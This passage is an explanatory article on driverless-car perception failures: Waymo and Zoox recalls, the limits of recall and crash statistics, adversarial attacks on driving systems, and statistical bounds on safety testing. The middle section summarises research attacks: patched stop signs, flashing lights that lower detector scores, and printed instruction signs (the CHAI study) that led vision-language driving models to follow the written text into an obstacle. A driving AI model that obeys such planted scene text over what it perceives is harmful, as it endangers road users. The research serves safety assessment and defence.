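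Restrictions like these only work if somebody can predict where the water will be, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. The restrictions may also have been too narrow. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

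Any given road seldom floods, and a training set recorded mostly in dry weather may contain very few examples of flooded roads. But one storm can flood many roads at once, so a large fleet is likely to encounter several flooded roads on the same day.

### Closed freeway lanes

The cause of the work-zone recall, which covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles, is less certain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events on three dates. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. The filing also refers to "other events" without listing them.

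Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco, told CBS News that his Waymo sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. The car eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

The Phoenix events appear to be perception failures, since the vehicles did not recognise the signs. Waymo attributes what happened in the Bay Area to the system not recognising the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards. The first cause is a perception failure. The second would be a planning failure, in which the system may have recognised the cones but treated something else, perhaps a fast vehicle behind it, as the greater danger.

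Engineers with access to the vehicle's logs could test whether perception errors contributed by replaying the scene with correct labels for every cone and sign and rerunning the planner. If the vehicle still drove between the cones, better perception alone would not have prevented the event. If it stayed out, the missing labels were at least part of the cause. The cause could also differ between vehicles, which may be why the filing uses "and/or".

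The 13 events are not independent evidence, because every vehicle in the fleet runs much the same software. If one car mishandles a closure, the next one probably will too. The seven Bay Area events might all be the same failure.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new version recognised freeway work zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo therefore changed both perception and planning. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and enabled remote staff to help more.

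The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a further recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The recall lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo had updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, and the three later vehicles entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

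Waymo attributed these events to "unusual circumstances", in the wording of The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But eleven events in 40 days suggest that the circumstances are fairly common for a fleet of this size. Construction is also an ordinary part of freeway driving, and Waymo had chosen to operate on freeways. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo only began offering freeway rides in 2025, so closed lanes may still be rare in its training data.

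### California's freeway restriction

The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, starting on 11 November 2026. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that Waymo's freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited cases in which its vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

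The order also followed an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were conducting a traffic break, a kind of rolling roadblock. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder.

The restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. CBS News reports that the company must provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, and the DMV will then decide whether freeway operations can resume. Waymo can still drive on surface streets, and it told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

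The dates of the November events are a little unclear. Groveman said three vehicles entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The recall filing also describes three vehicles, but on 9 November. These could be two events, or one event that a source misdated. Only the later date would mean that vehicles entered a coned-off lane after the software update of 6 November.

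### Smoke at a fire scene

Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles after one of them drove into an active fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had cordoned it off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the empty vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed, and first responders closed two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox found no injuries.

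The filing describes a system that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which makes perception the most likely cause. It does not record what each sensor registered. Smoke is difficult partly because it hides whatever is behind it. It also has to count as a hazard in its own right, even though it has no fixed shape and the car could physically drive through it. A lidar pulse can bounce off dense smoke, but software that removes such reflections to stop a car from braking for steam or exhaust fumes might remove those from smoke as well. (Nothing in the filing indicates whether this happened.)

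Zoox already had operational measures for keeping its vehicles away from active fires, and it strengthened them after deciding on the recall. It then released a software update on 15 July that improved smoke detection. Hazards such as a new fire can't be mapped in advance, so the vehicle has to recognise that it is leaving its operating domain, and it may have to do so with the same network that misses the smoke.

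The scene seems to have been rare for the fleet as well as for the training data, since Zoox found no similar event in its records. But those records are limited evidence, because the recalled software had been on the road for only about two months when the event occurred, in a fleet of around a hundred vehicles.

A week before the Zoox recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

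### An officer out of view and a stopped school bus

Waymo's second November recall concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the most detailed account of the 8 May 2026 crash that led to it. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies isn't an especially strong source, but the Straits Times' report on the two recalls confirms that, before the collision, the robotaxi had followed an officer's directions and the officer was temporarily out of view.

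The network may have described every image correctly. It recognised the signal when the officer was visible, and the officer did not appear in the images taken while traffic blocked the view. The vehicle seems to have lacked a record that the instruction to stop still applied. Like the resets in Tempe, this is a failure to carry information from one moment to the next, which a test on separate images would not reveal. Officers directing traffic are a normal part of city driving, so the scene is hard to describe as outside the domain. Waymo finished updating its vehicles on 6 November.

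The recall over stopped school buses more clearly involves planning. US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The Waymo had evidently detected a reason to slow down, but it either failed to recognise that the arm was still out or recognised the arm and applied the wrong rule.

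In November 2025, Waymo completed a software fix to stop its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, as Engadget reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Perception may or may not have been a factor in that crash.

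### Why recalls do not give a failure rate

The number of vehicles in a recall is the size of the affected fleet, not the number of failures. All the vehicles run the defective software, so the recall reports on floods, work zones and smoke each give 100% as the estimated share with the defect. Dividing the 13 work-zone events by the 3,871 recalled vehicles doesn't give the probability that a Waymo will enter a closed lane.

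Calculating that probability requires knowing how many times the vehicles approached a closure. The failure rate would be one in ten if there were 130 approaches, but one in 1,000 if there were 13,000. The filing does not give this number, although Waymo could probably estimate it from its own recordings and from lists of planned roadworks.

The number of events is uncertain too. If a detector misses a cone in one image and finds it in the next, the miss will usually not appear in any public record. Companies also differ in how much they look for problems and how soon they report them. Zoox issued a recall after one event, while Waymo's first work-zone recall followed at least 13 events. A company that monitors its vehicles closely may therefore have more recalls than a less careful competitor with a worse system.

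The rate can't be estimated precisely from a single event, even if the count is perfect. One smoke event in two months is statistically compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6 for that period.

Mileage and crash figures have a clearer denominator, but they don't measure perception failures. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The paper also notes that driverless-car companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA over twelve months. Dividing these crashes by Waymo's miles would not give Waymo's crash rate, because the crash reports come from several companies and the figures cover different periods.

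Waymo claims that its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Rivers repeats the figure. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison depends on which human drivers and which roads it uses. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The falling rate supports the claim that the vehicles are improving, but it does not compare them with human drivers.

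A system could have all the failures described here and still have a very low crash rate. The eleven closed-lane events in October and November caused no collisions, so crash counts omit them, even though a worker could have been standing in any of those lanes. Crash rates also average over all driving, most of which is routine, so like the average test score, they can look excellent while the system regularly fails in one uncommon situation.

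The incidents after Waymo's school-bus software update show that it did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have made each encounter with a school bus considerably safer. The recall covers software from 20 August to 5 November 2025, a period of 11 weeks. NHTSA opened its inquiry about 53 weeks later, or roughly 41 weeks excluding school holidays. If the update had cut the weekly number of incidents by two thirds, about 55% of the incidents across both periods would still have happened after it. That share would be higher if the fleet grew, which it probably did, since Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026.

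## Can ordinary lights and objects, or altered ones, make a vehicle misread a scene?

The vehicles in these recalls mishandled floodwater, smoke and traffic cones that nobody had put there to mislead them. But people can also place things on or beside a road to mislead vehicles. A flashing blue light may belong to a police car at an accident or to someone who wants to confuse passing cars, and the camera could record the same pixels in both cases. A patterned sticker on a stop sign is more clearly deliberate, because somebody had to search for its pattern.

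### Flashing emergency lights

*PaniCar* (Elad Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts from 16 documented incidents in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. Distracted drivers were a primary cause, but the public record does not explain what the cars' perception systems did.

The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, filmed cars fitted with emergency lights using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems: a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and five simpler products. They ran four widely used open-source detectors on the footage. A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5.

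In the Tesla footage, the scores for the filmed car stayed above 0.9 while its lights were off. Once the lights were on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. One detector, SSD, scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

The timing of these swings is good evidence that the light caused them. With one blue light, the scores of all four detectors oscillated about 1.3 times per second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured the same frequency. Feldman and colleagues explain that flare from the lamp changes the car's colours in the image, so the detector's input changes over the course of each flash.

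The size of the effect depended on the lamp and on how bright the surroundings were. Faster R-CNN, another of the four detectors, lost very little with a blue light, but with a blue and red one it scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Scores also stayed high in daylight. In a test at different light levels, the lowest Faster R-CNN score with the lights on was 0.95 in bright sun and 0.59 in darkness. Even the lower score would pass a threshold of 0.5.

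Feldman and colleagues also built a remedy, which they call Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each frame, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night-time images with artificial flashes, looks at the result. The original detector still processes the original frame, so that none of its detections are lost. The team tested the parts that do the new work on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles:

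| Detector | Average confidence before | After retraining only | After flare removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Retraining accounts for nearly all of the gain for Faster R-CNN, so its problem looks like a gap in the training data. YOLOv3 needed both parts, which together raised its average minimum score from 0.18 to 0.59 and the share of detections above 0.5 from 51% to 100%, and added about 5 milliseconds per frame. But the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a strict threshold would have done worse. False alarms aren't included in any of the metrics, so a detector that had become more confident about everything would score well on most of them.

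The study does not show that flashing lights caused any of the Tesla crashes. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector or to footage from the crashes, and they do not determine why the cars' radar did not detect the parked vehicles. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights. I'd therefore treat flare only as a plausible contributor to the crashes.

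### Altered signs on commercial cars

Research on deliberate triggers has focused on traffic signs. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, report that two teams designed physical stop signs that a recognition system classified as speed limit signs. Lu and colleagues objected that such signs would not fool a modern system, because a moving car observes the sign repeatedly. Chen and colleagues then showed that some altered signs still could. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system and reported that its signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving conditions.

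Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how far such results carry over to other cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands and tried patches from three earlier methods designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. Each method had two versions, developed against different public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so the team had 30 combinations of patch, sign and car, and ran each one three times.

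In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patch failed every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, it succeeded every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on detectors not used to develop the patches. One of the three methods had previously fooled a commercial car, but it fooled none of these four.

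Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since a patch that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The failure of all 84 runs across 28 combinations is stronger evidence. However, the cars drove at only 5 mph for safety, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. This gave them far more chances to detect the sign, so the patches might work more often at normal speeds.

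### What a memory for signs changes

Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these systems kept the sign in memory until the car had passed its position.

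To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds on each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, then

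chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 50% and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of creating one is 97%. Averaging over all frames, as earlier studies did, gives 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to the three hiding methods, this time with full access to the detectors. The average success per frame was 57%, 87% and 48%. With memory included, the estimates fell to 6.6%, 45% and 5.2%.

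These lower figures depend on the stretches being independent, which they probably are not, because the same patch is on the same sign in the same light throughout. If the attack succeeded or failed on all five stretches together, the chance of hiding the sign in the example would be 50%, not 3%. The road tests also suggest that the stretches are not independent, since every combination gave the same result all three times.

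Memory for signs does not fully explain why the patches failed on commercial cars. The one car without such a memory resisted all six stop-sign patches, while the car that two patches fooled had one. Differences between the detectors must also matter.

The calculation also applies to accidental errors. If a detector briefly mistakes an advertisement for a speed limit sign, a system with this kind of memory could keep the false limit until the vehicle has passed the advertisement. Adding memory to protect against missed signs therefore also makes false detections last longer.

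### Models that read text in the scene

A patch on a stop sign exploits patterns that people would ignore. Driving systems built on vision-language models can read, so ordinary words on a sign might also mislead them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with short instructions in street images and asked one such system, DriveLM, what the vehicle should do. They counted an attack as successful if DriveLM chose the action the attacker wanted.

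On images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, DriveLM running on GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate was 51%, compared with 33% without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 points.

The team then tested printed signs using a small robot car with another robot parked in front of it, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly directed the car to proceed about 4% of the time without a sign and 88% of the time with a sign on the parked robot. In one case the model's output described the obstacle, read the sign correctly and identified the collision risk, but still concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to go on.

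The model followed the writing on a piece of paper over what it had detected in the scene. This is not a misreading in the usual sense, so a better detector would not have helped. Not every sign worked, and in two street scenes DriveLM stopped for pedestrians despite a written instruction. The experiments also used general-purpose models without special training for driving, and did not test a commercial vehicle.

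A vehicle cannot ignore all text, because some of it keeps people safe. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, illustrate this with three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". One directs the car around a roadblock, another has nothing to do with its route, and the last would send it off a cliff. They tested seven models. Many made little use of helpful text even when they could read it, and models with better spatial perception tended to follow misleading instructions more readily than helpful ones.

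Their proposed defence separates perception from the decision and judges whether each instruction is reliable. They report that it kept over 95% of the helpful cues and let through about 3% of the misleading ones. Their main test sets covered image editing and household robots, so these rates may not hold for driving.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It tested a driving model that reasons before acting and found that clearly written malicious prompts, which the model often ignored, hardly changed the planned path. But a model that resists such prompts may still be misled by a sign in the scene.

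Text can also do harm by delaying a decision, even if the decision doesn't change. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a robot's model reason for longer and so respond later. At 30 mph, a car travels more than 13 metres during each second of delay. Attacks on these models can also use patterns instead of words. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that patterned textures on objects led several models to give wrong driving commands.

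### From a misreading to a collision

Whether a misreading leads to a dangerous action depends partly on how long it lasts. If a light flashes 1.3 times per second and the detector loses a parked car for half of each cycle, each gap lasts just under 0.4 seconds. A vehicle approaching at 100 km/h covers about 11 metres in that time. A tracker that keeps objects for a full second after the last detection would retain the car through each gap.

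Feldman and colleagues ran three trackers on their footage and concluded that tracking does not compensate for the lost detections. They based this on the confidence score over time, but a tracker can keep following an object while its score dips. A more useful measure would be how often the trackers lost the car altogether. I doubt that flicker this regular could hide a parked police car until impact, unless the flashing also delays the first detection or distorts the car's estimated position.

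A very brief misreading can also cause a crash if it comes at the wrong moment. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) changed what the detector reported to the rest of a simulated driving system, without altering the images. They could delete a car from individual frames, move it slightly or rotate it. They searched for the sequence of reports with the highest perception score that still made the vehicle collide.

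The first stage of the search hides one car for the whole run. If that causes a collision, the search shortens the time the car is hidden until the collision only just happens. The second stage makes random changes, restoring some of the missing detections and adding small position errors, and keeps a change only if the score improves and the vehicle still crashes.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search found a crash with one missed detection and 389 correct ones. The reported positions were off by an average of 6 centimetres. This sequence scored 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection quality. Most of the sequences found in the five test scenarios scored higher than 99% of the results of BEVFusion, a strong camera and lidar detector, on real recordings. (That comparison flatters them somewhat, because the search left properties such as each car's size and speed correct.)

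Small position errors can matter this much because they distort the tracker's estimate of movement. If the reported position drifts by 5 centimetres per frame at 20 frames per second, a stationary car appears to move at 1 metre per second. Sadeghi and colleagues observed that the search produced shifts of this kind, which misled the tracker. The errors also clustered when the vehicle was close to another car.

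The planner and its task made a large difference. When the vehicle only had to follow another car in its lane, the search needed at least 63 missed detections out of 473 to cause a collision. If the planner had more room for error, causing a collision in the other scenarios would presumably take worse perception scores too. An independent sensor may also prevent a crash if the same trigger does not affect it.

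These crashes happened in simulation, and nobody showed that a real scene would make a detector produce exactly these errors. But the crashes do show that a perception score can fail to reflect how much an error's timing and distance from the car matter.

### Which of these inputs are in-distribution?

Emergency lights at night are in-distribution for any recording plan that includes night driving, but they may still be missing from the sample. Feldman and colleagues found that BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, lacked emergency vehicles with their lights on at night, although about 27,500 of its images were taken at night.

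Signs with ordinary stickers, dirt or graffiti are also in-distribution, but an optimised patch almost certainly isn't, for the same reason that engineered pixel noise isn't. It is harder to say whether a sign reading "PROCEED" is in-distribution. Streets are full of text and the word is common, but a car recording data might never encounter it on an obstacle.

The sequences that Sadeghi and colleagues found are inputs to the planner, so the relevant distribution is that of the detector's errors. They were highly plausible under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, even though the team had already adjusted the system until 100 random samples from that model caused no collision in any scenario. Random sampling could have missed the dangerous sequences because they are isolated. Small random changes to them usually removed the collision, so the region around each one may have very little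 probability. The researchers could not calculate the total probability of all such regions, so they could not show whether it was low enough to be safe.

### When someone chooses the input

Vehicles seldom meet scenes like the dark-clothed person on the wet road, so accidental triggers rarely endanger people. But someone can deliberately create an input that would never occur by chance, such as a patch stuck on a stop sign, and every passing car will then encounter it.

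Let L(x) be the probability that a vehicle acts dangerously when it meets input x, and let a be the share of encounters that an attacker controls. The overall risk per encounter is then at most

(1 − a) · E_p[ L(x) ] + a · max_{x in A} L(x)

where A is the set of inputs that the attacker is able to create. Suppose that a dangerous misreading happens by chance at one intersection in ten million. If attackers control one intersection in a million and use a sign that works half the time, they cause five times as many dangerous misreadings as chance does.

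Driving more test miles improves the estimate of the first term but provides almost no information about the second. The value of a depends on what people decide to do, and it could rise within days if somebody published a sign that vehicles misread. If a fleet runs identical software, every vehicle in it would probably misread that sign.

The 6.7% average success rate in the commercial tests also understates this risk, because it applies to an attacker who picks a patch at random. An attacker with access to the vulnerable car could try all six stop-sign patches and keep one of the two that worked every time. The success rate against that car would then be closer to 100%, at least under the test conditions.

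Attackers have easier options, such as stealing the stop sign, which may be why the threat has remained mostly a research topic. But other drivers would notice a missing sign, whereas a patched one still looks like a stop sign to them, so it could stay in place longer and affect only the cars that misread it.

In their replies to Feldman and colleagues, NHTSA discussed the weakness as a problem with how driver-assistance systems respond to emergency lights, while Tesla said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside the scope of its programme for rewarding security reports. A car that fails to detect an obstacle behind a flashing light has the same fault whoever switched the light on. After a repair, however, police cars will go on using the same lights, while an attacker can look for another pattern that still works.

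## How much testing would show that dangerous misreadings are rare enough?

A repair removes a known misreading but does not show how many others remain. Suppose engineers test a detector on n independent scenes, and it misreads each one with probability p. It gets through the whole test without a failure with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn = −ln(0.05), or 2.996. Engineers who see no failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

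p < 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the detector misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes. This means that a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that the detector's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

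A low miss rate is harder to demonstrate for rare scenes because finding enough examples takes many images. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of dark-clothed people on wet roads under a low sun, engineers need it to detect about 300 of them in a row. If one image in 100,000 shows such a person, they would need about 30 million independent, randomly sampled images to find that many.

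### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the bound to whole vehicles, treating each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. US road traffic caused 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance an autonomous fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

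When Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive the required distance before release. That distance looks more achievable now, since Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California alone in under three years. But about half of those miles were with passengers, so much of the evidence was collected after the release it was supposed to justify.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would expect 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none, so it would usually fail a test that allows no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers needs more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. The human benchmark also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

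A test needs fewer miles if it counts more frequent events. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the failure-free distance for them is 3.9 million miles. Dangerous misreadings should be more common than injuries. If one in 1,000 misreadings of this kind led to a death, a fleet could support the same claim about deaths by driving 275,000 miles without one. But nobody knows this ratio well, and it probably differs between a missed pedestrian and a missed traffic cone.

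### One failure, one update

A death during the test raises the required distance. The probability of at most one failure is e^(−pn)(1 + pn), which falls to 5% at pn = 4.74. A fleet with one death therefore needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, 160 million more than a fleet with none.

Strictly, this holds only if the testers decided in advance to drive 435 million miles and allow one death. Suppose instead that they would stop at 275 million miles if nobody had died, and otherwise continue to 435 million. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

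A software update can weaken the claim more than a death can, because without further assumptions it resets n to zero. The hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's example cover about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company updated its software every month, it could not show that any single version had a death rate below 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate.

Companies update their software to make their vehicles safer, so discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too harsh. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) tries to use the trend across updates instead. It fits models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo data with 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. The models' forecasts differed at first, but after a correction for past forecasting errors, most gave a median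 distance to the next disengagement of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues warn against using such forecasts for rare, serious failures. The latest update could have raised the failure rate sharply, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

Engineers can also test a new version of a perception network on stored recordings instead of driving the miles again. This test is fair only if nobody has used the recordings to improve the network. Willers and colleagues note that developers tend to keep training until the network meets its goals on the test set, which makes the final score too high. Developers are most likely to train on the scenes that an earlier version misread, so the new version may pass them without being any better at similar scenes.

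### Where the assumptions break

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change and that test conditions have the same distribution as conditions in use. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they aren't independent. If every 100 frames amount to one independent scene, a failure-free test on 3 million frames supports a bound of 1 in 10,000, whereas treating every frame as independent would give 1 in a million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence as approximate at best for software that makes successive decisions on the same journey.

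The network's inputs can change even without an update. Willers and colleagues mention new vehicle models that appear on the road after testing, and cameras that sit at slightly different angles because of manufacturing tolerances. A test with one prototype includes none of this variation in camera angle.

A mismatch between test scenes and those met in service can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose rain makes up 1% of the test scenes but 10% of the scenes in service. A failure-free test of n scenes contains only n/100 in the rain, so the failure rate in rain could be as high as 300/n. Those failures alone would give an overall failure rate in service of 30/n, ten times the nominal bound of 3/n.

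Somebody also has to notice each failure. A crash is hard to overlook, but if the network misses a pedestrian who then steps back, nobody will know unless a reviewer checks the recording. If reviewers catch only half of all misreadings, a test in which they find none supports an upper bound of 6/n on the misreading rate.

False alarms are also difficult to count, because when a safety monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The failure count then depends partly on a simulation.

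### Giving credit for prior evidence

Unlike the 3/n bound, conservative Bayesian inference uses evidence that engineers had before the test. Researchers had applied it to systems such as nuclear protection software before Zhao and colleagues extended it to vehicles that sometimes fail.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only two statements. The first is a degree of confidence, θ, that the vehicle already meets its design target, a failure rate of at most ε. The second is a lower limit on the failure rate of any vehicle, such as 10^−15 deaths per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the vehicle after the test.

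If there are no failures, this worst prior allows only two failure rates. It puts the assessor's confidence θ on ε and the remaining doubt just above the claimed bound p, because that is where an unsafe vehicle has the best chance of driving n miles without a failure. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then

θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a rate 100 times lower. They calculated that reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. The other figures in the table follow from their theorem.

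| Prior confidence in the target | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the method requires almost exactly the same distance as Kalra and Paddock's. The shorter distance at 90% comes from near-certainty, before testing, that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is a much stronger claim than the one the test is meant to support.

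After a single death, the strong prior hardly helps. Under the worst prior, a vehicle that meets its target is now as safe as the floor allows. Such a vehicle would almost never have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. The result is also sensitive to the floor, which is little more than a guess. Raising the floor from 10^−15 to 10^−12 would cut the 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million.

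*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulations, or from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But a subsystem that stops the car for obstacles still has to detect them. If it relies on the same network or camera as the main system, it may miss the same person the main system misses. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

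Salako and Muhammad show that confidence also depends on which types of failure occur. In their example, a monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its design target, and assumes a minimum total failure rate but not a minimum for each type of failure. The monitor then raises one false alarm. The assessor's assumptions allow the belief that a monitor that meets the target never raises false alarms, and under that belief this monitor cannot meet it. The guaranteed confidence therefore drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

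If each type of failure has its own floor, confidence in the monitor can recover after a finite number of successes. An assessor whose records show one failure but not its type can also regain confidence, but partly because that information is missing. Salako and Muhammad therefore warn that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors use the data cautiously.

### Sampling dangerous scenes more often

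Random tests contain very few of the scenes that worry engineers most. Willers and colleagues point out that adding these rare scenes distorts the test's estimate of the error rate in service, but leaving them out means the network may enter service untested on them.

For instance, a detector might misread 100 of 10,000 random images, an error rate of 1%. If engineers then add 1,000 wet-road scenes and it misreads 200 of those, the combined error rate is 2.7%. That rate depends on how many wet-road scenes they added, so it doesn't estimate how often the detector would misread images on real roads.

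When the frequency of scenes is known, importance sampling can reduce the amount of testing needed. Let P(x) be the probability of encountering scene x in use.

1. Choose test probabilities Q(x) that make dangerous scenes more common.
2. Draw n scenes according to Q, run the system on each and record the failures.
3. Give each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), so that a scene that is 1,000 times too common in the test counts for a thousandth.
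4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

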